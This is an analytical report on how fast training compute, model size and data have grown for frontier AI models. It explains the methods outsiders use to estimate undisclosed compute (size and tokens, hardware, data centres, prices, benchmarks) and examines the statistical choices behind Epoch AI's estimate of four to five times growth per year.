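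Raw text is not the immediate limit on dataset size. Epoch AI notes that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, about ten times as many as the largest models are trained on. But much of that text is of little use for training, and Stanford HAI cites projections that developers could run out of suitable human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

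### Omdia's finding on model size

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x per year and training data 3.7x per year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that active parameters have grown about 1.35x per year. This is only a rough guide, because the two rates cover different models and years, and some of the compute went into repeated data and post-training. For open-weight models, dividing 3.7x by the 3.1x annual growth in tokens per active parameter gives about 1.2x per year.

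The market-research firm Omdia found even slower growth. According to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), the firm calculated that the parameter counts of frontier models rose more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2021 but had grown only about 5% per year since then.

Omdia's announcement doesn't explain how it handled closed models with undisclosed sizes. It must have left them out, relied on leaks, or inferred their sizes from speed and price. An error of a factor of two in the latest sizes could turn 5% annual growth over five years into anything from a 9% annual decline to a 21% annual rise. Stanford HAI also finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but warns that this probably understates real growth because the leading developers now withhold many sizes.

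Omdia seems to have relied on at least one undisclosed size. In an earlier article, its analyst Alexander Harrowell wrote that no model larger than GPT-4 had appeared since 2023, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. The claim is also doubtful for later models, since Stanford HAI puts xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at nearly 90 times the size of a 32-billion-parameter model, which would give it almost 3 trillion parameters.

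Omdia's growth rate also depends on which model it started from. Growth of 5% per year is only 28% over five years. If Omdia had started from Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, the largest models of 2026 would have fewer than 700 billion. Kimi K2 had already passed that in 2025. Omdia probably started from a mixture-of-experts model such as Google's Switch Transformer, which had about 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. From Switch Transformer to Kimi K3, the largest known total parameter count has grown about 11% per year. Omdia's conclusion that total size has grown slowly since 2021 is therefore plausible, even if the exact rate isn't reliable.

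Harrowell's explanation for the slowdown is less convincing. He attributes much of it to agents, which get part of their performance from software tools that run on cheaper, conventional processors. Agents may have reduced the need for larger models in 2025 and 2026, but they weren't in wide use when growth slowed. Chinchilla and the cost of serving users fit the dates better.

Training compute can grow quickly even when total parameter counts grow slowly. GPT-4 reportedly has about as many total parameters as the Switch Transformer, but Epoch AI estimates that it took about 250 times as much compute to train, because OpenAI used more data and far more active parameters. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose about 24-fold, while total parameters rose perhaps 1.6-fold. The remaining factor of 15 must have come from more tokens, a larger share of active parameters, or post-training.

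## How compute has been estimated since developers stopped disclosing it in 2023

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, training tokens and total compute, and in 2022 Google published the sizes of PaLM and its training data. Readers could use these figures to calculate each model's training compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published none of these figures, and Anthropic and Google now withhold them for their largest models too. Since then, most compute figures for leading models have been outsiders' estimates. The best are accurate to within about 25%, and the worst could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

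### What developers stopped publishing

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

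The competitive reason for not disclosing GPT-4's size, data and compute is that a rival could learn which combination worked without paying for the experiments. The safety reason is presumably similar, since the same information would help developers who take fewer precautions.

According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI has scattered the documentation for its later models across system cards, launch posts and model pages. Other companies have also become less open. Stanford HAI notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's delay in publishing its Gemini 2.5 report drew the attention of British lawmakers.

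The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of the change in disclosure. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of which now concern compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports the latest results. The compute scores for the first two editions come from Tech Policy Press, a news site.

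| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Average score on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 17% |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 51% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 26% |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. For the first edition, the researchers scored what companies had already made public. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and several revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

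The drop in 2025 is probably real, but the overall scores don't measure its size well because the researchers replaced or revised most of the indicators. The compute indicators changed little, and without the four companies new to the index, the average compute score would have been about 30%, still far below 51%. Some companies stopped publishing what they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

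In the 2025 edition, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training runs. Neither company competes to carry out the largest runs. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on compute. Wan and colleagues point out that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

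The index understates how much outsiders can work out. It gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta no credit for disclosing the compute used in their final training runs, but all three published the sizes of their models and datasets, so anyone can calculate it.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access to compute figures that it doesn't require developers to publish. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute and time they used for training, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may therefore have better data on some models than any public database.

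### What analysts use instead

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The table groups them by the main evidence for each estimate, though a few estimates combine several kinds.

| Evidence | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compute figure taken directly from the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Model size and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
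| Hardware and training time, or cost | 7 | GPT-4, Grok 3, Mistral Large |
| Benchmark scores | 7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Comparison with another model | 3 | Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4 |
| No numerical estimate | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of these models, and none of the 19 are in the first two rows. For the models in the last row, Epoch AI could say only that they were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

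### Size and data, with Llama 3.1 405B as a check

The most reliable way to estimate undisclosed training compute is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by 6. If the developer has published both numbers, the result is usually within several percent of the compute used for pretraining. The estimate leaves out attention and any post-training that the developer doesn't describe. Large errors come from using the wrong inputs, such as total instead of active parameters.

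Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate its compute in two ways. The first uses 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second uses the hardware. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Meta's technical report gives a utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training. At 40%, the total is:

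30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Across the full range of utilisation, the hardware method gives 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10–25% more than the first method. Attention accounts for about four percentage points of the gap. Most of the rest is probably idle time. Meta measured utilisation while training was running, but GPU-hours also include time spent waiting for a failed machine to be replaced or a run to restart. Dividing the first method's result by the chips' full capacity gives an average utilisation of about 35%.

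This is close to the best agreement that can be expected, because Meta disclosed every input. For most models from other leading developers, analysts have to guess at least two of the inputs.

### Hardware, training time and cost

Developers sometimes publish the type of chip and the training time but leave out the rest. For iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30%:

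2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Both assumptions are reasonable for a large company in 2020. At 50% utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the estimate would be 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

For GPT-4, even the number of chips and the training time are second-hand. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, published details of the model and its training infrastructure that it had gathered "from many sources". Epoch AI used reports of this kind for its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. These assumptions reproduce that figure:

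| Input | Value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 NVIDIA A100s | 10,000 to 25,000 |
| Training time | 95 days | 90 to 100 days |
| Peak speed (16-bit) | 312 trillion FLOP/s | – |
| Utilisation | 33% | 20% to 50% |

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The training time comes from Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an analysis for Epoch AI. The 33% utilisation follows from Epoch AI's total, the chips and the training time.

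If GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, as reported, a typical utilisation of 30–50% gives between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 20% that OpenAI achieved with GPT-3, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25. The number of chips matters more. Some commentators have put it as low as 10,000, which would reduce the estimate to 8 × 10^24 unless the run also lasted longer. Epoch AI's confidence grade for GPT-4 allows for error by a factor of 31, far more than any of these changes would produce, because the reports may be wrong.

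Another option is to start from the cost. Dividing the cost of a run by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same:

**training compute = cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation**

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this relationship in reverse to convert compute into dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

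Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, then at Denain and Wu's prices and a utilisation of 30–50%, training it on H100s took between 7 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The top of each range is eight or nine times the bottom, because three inputs are each uncertain by about a factor of two and these uncertainties multiply. An estimate made this way will be too high if Anthropic's figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

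### Evidence from data centres

Large data centres are difficult to hide. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and permits, which help show how much power a site can draw. Analysts can convert the power into a number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI, the rest of the server raises this by a factor of 1.82, and cooling and other losses in a modern data centre add another 8%:

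700 × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1,380 watts per H100

A site with 100 megawatts can therefore run about 73,000 H100s. The same calculation is also reasonably accurate for sites with other chips. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, enough for about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing power is equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s.

Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to estimate the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. From satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that training took 90 to 165 days. The geometric means of these ranges, about 63,000 chips and 122 days, give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The lowest values give 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation,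 and the highest give 7 × 10^26 at 50%. The middle estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but only if several inputs were wrong in the same direction.

The number of chips at a site can also change during a run. xAI publicises its Colossus cluster in Memphis more than most companies publicise theirs. Buntz (2025) reports in *Grok-5* that the company took 122 days to install the first 100,000 GPUs and another 92 to double that number. An analyst who knows both GPU counts exactly could still misestimate the compute of a run that overlapped with the expansion by a factor of two.

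The biggest weakness of data-centre evidence is that it shows only how much training a company could have done. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time OpenAI took to complete one. Outsiders can't tell from a satellite image whether such a site is training one very large model, running thousands of small experiments or answering users' questions. The problem is worse for company-wide figures. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100s, but most of that capacity doesn't go to a single run.

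Extrapolating from a developer's resources can give a misleading estimate of training compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Prices and output speed

Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's size from its price and speed. To generate each token, the hardware has to read all the active parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how large a model can be at a given generation speed. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If a model on such a server generates 130 tokens per second for one user, it reads at most about 200 billion bytes per token. That is enough for about 200 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, or 100 billion at 16 bits.

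Prices give a looser limit on a model's size. A company that charges less per token than it would cost to run a 500-billion-parameter model is either running something smaller or losing money, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Estimates based on speed will be too low if the analyst doesn't know that the server uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. The server then produces several tokens for each read of the large model's parameters.

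Even an accurate parameter count doesn't show how many tokens a model was trained on. Erdil inferred that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, with a possible error of a factor of two. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. If OpenAI used a number in that range for GPT-4o, training a 200-billion-parameter model would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Including Erdil's possible error widens the range to between 9 × 10^24 and 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a factor of ten.

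Prices are even less informative about a model's later training. xAI charged the same for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which suggests that the two models were about the same size but doesn't show how much more compute xAI spent on training Grok 4.

### Benchmark scores

When a developer reveals almost nothing, analysts can compare its model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to scores against training compute, because scores start near the level of guessing, rise with compute and flatten as they approach 100%. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across the available benchmarks.

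Better algorithms produce higher scores from the same compute, so the estimate depends on the comparison models. Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, which it thought were the closest match for the leading closed models of 2024.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated them from the others:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
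|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

It also removed all three Llama 3 models at once and estimated their compute at 0.5, 3.2 and 1.2 times the actual values. Across all seven tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

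The method overestimated compute in five of only seven tests, as would be expected for models more efficient than those used to fit the curve. Closed models may well be more efficient too, and Anthropic has said that outsiders overestimate its compute. The error should also grow as algorithms improve, which is why Epoch AI didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, because they use extra computation to answer each question and their scores therefore depend on more than training.

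Distillation can also cause this method to overestimate compute, because a small model that has learned from a larger one may score far higher than its own training compute would normally produce. Few estimates of this kind have support from the developer, but Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company didn't involve a larger or more expensive model in its training. He also said that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with the estimate.

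The benchmark method probably underestimated GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. The data-centre evidence points to about four times as much, and even the lowest combination of chips, days and utilisation above gives a higher figure. The hardware evidence is more convincing because the benchmark estimate is right only if OpenAI turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the developers of the comparison models did. Epoch AI later wrote that it had better evidence about the model's cluster and training time than about its compute in FLOP.

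Video models had no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP because people preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen and both companies had plenty of chips. This may be right, but the method can't produce a figure useful in a trend.

### Number format, utilisation and reused models

Analysts who agree on a run's chips and training time can still disagree about its compute, often because they assume different number formats. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and the H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A wrong guess about the format can therefore double or halve an estimate based on hardware. Calculating compute from model size and tokens avoids this problem because the number of operations is the same in either format.

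Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, based on details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled it up. At 40% utilisation, that is 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP if all the training used 16-bit numbers, or 7.0 × 10^26 if it all used 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's published total of about 5 × 10^26 is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. To reach that total entirely with 16-bit numbers, xAI would have needed 57% utilisation, which is more than Epoch AI considers typical.

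An analyst can also overestimate a chip's capacity by copying the wrong speed from its data sheet. NVIDIA's most prominent speeds for the H100 assume "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the numbers in a calculation. Developers don't normally use it for training, so these figures are twice the real capacity.

Utilisation also depends on the chip and the kind of training. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pretraining by two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with Epoch AI's usual 30–50%. The H800 chips in their calculation have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections to other chips. At the lower utilisation, the same number of chip-hours would yield about half as many operations.

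Nobody seems to know what utilisation to assume for reinforcement learning. Most of the work is generating text, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% in the main text of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. If a developer spends half its chip-hours on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half on pretraining at 40%, the average is 25%. An analyst who assumes 40% throughout would overestimate total compute by 60%.

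Developers also make many new releases by training an older pretrained model further. As with OpenVLA, Epoch AI's figure for such a release includes the compute that went into the older model. If a developer takes a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 4 × 10^24, the new release has a total of 4.4 × 10^25. This total is appropriate for comparing models, because the new model benefits from all of that training. But adding up these totals would overstate how much compute a company used in a year, because it would count the original run again with every release. Denain and Wu therefore counted each base model once when they added up companies' spending.

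The hardware method can also miss most of the total if outsiders don't know whether a developer started from an old model, because the chips and training time for the latest run might cover only the additional 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Errors that models share

If errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so an average over many models will be more accurate than a typical single estimate. With ten models, each typically wrong by a factor of three, the average on a logarithmic scale would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.4. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that analysts make for every model, so if all ten estimates are three times too high, the average will be three times too high as well.

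The estimates share many errors, because analysts often assume the same utilisation for many runs and base some estimates on others. The start-up Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 did better than its predecessor, which had used that much. Epoch AI's estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 start from a range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its estimate for Grok 4 starts from Grok 3, so if the earlier estimates are wrong, the later ones probably are too.

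Denain and Wu accounted for errors shared across models by running 50,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a single value for utilisation and a single price per chip-hour and applied them to every model. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the results look too certain. The random factors that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022 covered only independent errors.

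Shared errors have less effect on growth rates. As with gaps in the database, a constant error shifts the whole trend line, and the slope changes only if the error changes over time:

**measured growth = true growth × (error factor at the end ÷ error factor at the start)^(1 ÷ years)**

The move from 16-bit to 8-bit training could produce an error of this kind. Suppose all developers switched over three years and analysts who relied on hardware data didn't notice. Their estimates would be correct at the start and half the true value at the end, so true growth of 5x per year would look like 4x. Over the 16 years since 2010, the same mistake would lower the estimated growth rate only to 4.8x per year.

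Benchmark estimates could distort the trend in the opposite direction, and by more. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach a given score, and analysts kept using a curve based on 2024 models, the overestimate would double every year. True growth of 5x per year would then look like 10x. Epoch AI avoids this by excluding newer models, but that leaves fewer data points for the most recent years.

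Comparisons between groups of models are more vulnerable to a constant error, because it can affect one group and not the other. Chinese developers often publish the size of their models and datasets, while the largest American developers mostly don't. If benchmark-based estimates for American models are double the true values, the ratio of American to Chinese compute will also look twice as large as it is. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but cautions that it can't fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because American developers haven't reported their figures.

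## The 2024 estimate of four to five times per year and the statistical choices behind it

In May 2024, Epoch AI published an analysis by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimating that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, which is now the most widely repeated figure on the subject. The analysis updates the 2022 study, with more than three times as many compute estimates for models released since 2010. Sevilla and Roldán used their judgement to choose the range from several fitted growth rates, which depend on the years included, the shape of the curve and the treatment of two Go programs.

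### Rates for notable and frontier models

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |

Epoch AI also found growth of about 5x per year for the largest language models since 2020 and 5x to 7x per year for the top models of three leading companies. It took the similarity of all these results as support for its range. But the results are much less independent than they look, because the groups overlap. GPT-4, for example, counts as a notable model, a frontier model, a top language model and a top OpenAI model.

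The second row's estimate, 4.4x growth among notable models after February 2022, is the least certain. Its interval runs from 1.5x, roughly what better hardware alone would provide, to 11.8x, slightly more than the rate OpenAI measured in 2018, so growth could have been much slower or much faster than before. Epoch AI still thought the 4.4x figure suggested that the trend had held since its last study.

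The interval is so wide because notable models released at the same time differ enormously in training compute. In Epoch AI's current list, models from February 2022 to May 2024 range from 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP for PeptideBERT, a small biology model, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, a billion times as much. A typical notable model lies about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the trend line, or a factor of about 60. Growth of 4.4x per year raises the line by only 1.4 orders of magnitude in those 27 months, which is less than the scatter. Between 2010 and May 2024 the line rose by almost nine orders of magnitude, so the same scatter mattered far less over that period.

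The usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope gives nearly the same interval:

**standard error of slope ≈ scatter ÷ (spread of dates × √number of models)**

Scatter and spread are both standard deviations here. Dates spread evenly over 27 months have a standard deviation of 0.65 years, and the current list has about 140 notable models from that period. The standard error is then 0.23 orders of magnitude per year, which gives a 90% interval of 1.8x to 10.7x. Epoch AI had fewer models in 2024, so its interval was somewhat wider. A longer period reduces the standard error much more than collecting more models does, because halving it that way takes four times as many models.

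### Comparing four curves

As in 2022, Epoch AI began with a log-linear regression. It then checked whether a different shape would fit better than a straight line. It compared four:

- A simple exponential is a single straight line on a logarithmic chart, with the same growth rate throughout.
- A kinked exponential consists of two straight lines that meet at a break date. Growth changes there, but compute doesn't jump.
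- A discontinuous exponential consists of two straight lines that don't have to meet, so compute can also jump up or down at the break.
- A hyperbolic curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart, because the growth rate itself keeps rising.

For the two curves with a break, Epoch AI searched for the date that gave the best fit and required at least ten models on each side of it.

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always follow the data more closely, even if it is only following noise. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, corrects for this with a penalty for each extra number. Apart from a constant that is the same for every curve, it is:

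**BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n)**

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable numbers in the curve, and a lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra adjustable number adds 5.8 points to the score, so it has to reduce the mean squared error by about 1.7% to be worth including. Under the convention Lohn uses, a difference in score of less than 2 points is insignificant and one of 5 to 10 is strong evidence.

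Epoch AI's second test was ten-fold cross-validation. It divided the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them, and measured how far the models in the remaining group lay from the curve. It repeated this until each group had been left out once. It then repeated the fits on 1,000 bootstrap samples and counted how often each curve beat the straight line.

For notable models, the straight line had the best BIC, but not by much. The hyperbolic curve was 2.7 points worse, the kinked one 6.2 and the discontinuous one 9.5. Their cross-validation errors were nearly the same, between 3.24 and 3.28. The kinked curve beat the straight line in 42% of resamples, and the discontinuous one did so in 46%.

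Epoch AI therefore couldn't rule out that growth among notable models had accelerated. In the kinked fit, the growth rate changes in December 2018 and is about 5.5x per year afterward, with an interval from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The upper end is so high because the best break fell in late 2023 in some resamples. The second line then covered only a few months, and a handful of large or small models could make it almost vertical.

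For frontier models, a curve with a break had a lower BIC than the straight line in every resample. The hyperbolic curve was far worse than the straight line, which is strong evidence against continuous acceleration at the frontier. A curve with a break also did better for the largest language models. For Google DeepMind's top models, the discontinuous curve had the best BIC but a larger cross-validation error than the straight line, so Epoch AI kept the straight line.

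### The slowdown of 2018 and the AlphaGo programs

Epoch AI prefers to describe the growth of frontier training compute as a trend with a kink in January 2018, after which growth slowed to 4.2x per year. The uncertainty interval for the date of the kink runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its table.

This fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two Go programs that distorted earlier trends. The next table shows the results with and without them.

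| AlphaGo programs | Curve | Break | Growth after break | 90% CI | BIC compared with straight line | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Kinked | January 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 20.9 better | 0.51 |
| Excluded | Discontinuous | August 2018 | 4.8x | 3.8x to 6.0x | 19.2 better | 0.54 |
| Included | Kinked | January 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x | 37.9 better | 0.63 |
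| Included | Discontinuous | June 2018 | 4.4x | 3.7x to 5.3x | 44.2 better | 0.60 |

Epoch AI reports that including the two outlier programs lowers recent growth to 3.3x, but that figure depends on using the kinked curve. This curve has to pass close to the programs' high values in 2017, so it rises more slowly afterwards. With the programs included, the discontinuous curve fits better by 6 points and gives 4.4x.

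Without the programs, the two curves differ by only 1.7 points, too little to matter, so the choice between 4.2x and 4.8x depends mostly on which curve is more plausible. The discontinuous curve's steeper second line probably starts below the end of the first, which would mean that the compute of frontier models suddenly fell in 2018. In a similar comparison of Chinese and other models, based on data from January 2025, Epoch AI rejected downward jumps as an implausible description of frontier scaling. The same reasoning favors the kinked curve and its estimate of 4.2x.

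The evidence for the kink is also weaker than its BIC suggests. When the AlphaGo programs are excluded, adding the kink reduces the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51. Growth at the frontier did slow around 2018, but a straight line at 5.3x per year describes the individual models almost as well as a kinked one.

Epoch AI's stated reason for excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master was that they used most of their compute to generate training data through simulated games. The distinction is reasonable, but Epoch AI kept AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which also learned from simulated games, so the real reason seems to have been the size of the AlphaGo compute estimates. Epoch AI has since reduced those estimates to 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Master. At those values, AlphaGo Zero would have ranked about fifth among the listed models when it appeared,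 and AlphaGo Master about tenth. Neither would be an outlier, so including them would barely change a new fit.

### Dates, cut-offs and the minimum number of models

Both long-run growth rates depend on the end date chosen. Up to June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models (90% CI: 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). With four more years of data, the rate for notable models rose to 4.1x and the rate for frontier models fell to 5.3x. A later Epoch AI fit to 428 notable models, some from 2025, gives 4.7x, although the headline figure above it is 4.4x. The rise for notable models may be a real acceleration, or it may come from inclusion rules that admit large recent models sooner than small ones.

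The start date matters for the frontier, because an average that includes the early 2010s mixes the fast growth of those years with the slower growth that followed. If the period starts close to when growth slowed, the exact year makes little difference. In a separate study of what drove the growth, Epoch AI measured 4.2x per year from 2018 on and got very similar results when it started in 2017 or 2019. Using the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10 also didn't change the rate significantly.

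The minimum number of models required on each side of a break can determine whether the analysis finds a break. In the 2025 comparison, Epoch AI required ten and found no break for large language models from outside China, with growth of 4.8x per year since 2018. With a minimum of five, the best fit had a break in late 2019 and growth of 4.4x per year afterwards. Epoch AI described the minimum as somewhat arbitrary. Using only the largest model at each date, instead of the top ten, gives growth of 4.2x per year in the same comparison.

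Depending on these choices, estimates of recent frontier growth range from 3.3x to 4.8x per year, which extends lower than Epoch AI's confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. A bootstrap interval accounts only for chance variation in which models are in the sample, not for the analyst's decisions about how to fit a trend to them.

### Why record-holders are not independent observations

Estimating the trend in the largest models from only the record-holders, the models that each used more compute than any before, has two problems. There are few record-holders, and they violate the regression's assumption that each model's distance from the trend line is independent of the others, so that high and low values gradually cancel out. After an unusually large model, later models can enter the data only if they used even more compute.

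If AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, as OpenAI estimated, the next record-holder must exceed that, however many large models appear in between. Even under Lohn's looser rule, which admits any model with at least a tenth of the record, nothing in Epoch AI's list qualifies for almost two years, until NVIDIA's Megatron-BERT in September 2019. One extreme project therefore adds a high point to the chart and excludes the ordinary models that would have shown it to be extreme.

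The record size would also rise as developers released more models, even if the average size stayed the same. If model sizes kept following the same bell-shaped distribution, the largest of the first 10 models would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of the first 100 about 2.5.

Epoch AI's top-10 rule weakens both effects but doesn't remove them, since a model still has to use more training compute than the tenth-largest of its predecessors. Frontier models can also share a training run. Epoch AI's current list includes PaLM, Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, all from 2022, with 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP each. Google made the last three by training PaLM further, so nearly all the compute in the four entries comes from one run. A bootstrap that draws them separately counts one decision by Google as four pieces of evidence, so its interval is too narrow.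 In its 2025 comparison, Epoch AI removed models that developers had made by separately fine-tuning another model.

### Lohn's slowdown and Epoch AI's reply

Lohn reported a slowdown five months before Epoch AI did. In his data, the kinked line scored 32 BIC points better than the straight one. Lohn also used a related measure, the Akaike information criterion, to put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. That calculation treats the data points as independent, so it greatly overstates the certainty. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes the change as steep growth through most of the 2010s, followed by slower growth at the start of the 2020s.

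Lohn also cited the dates of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after GPT-3. By Epoch AI's figures, each new model used roughly 70 to 170 times as much compute as its predecessor, so the growth of OpenAI's compute did slow sharply. But the early growth was fast mostly because OpenAI was catching up with the frontier.

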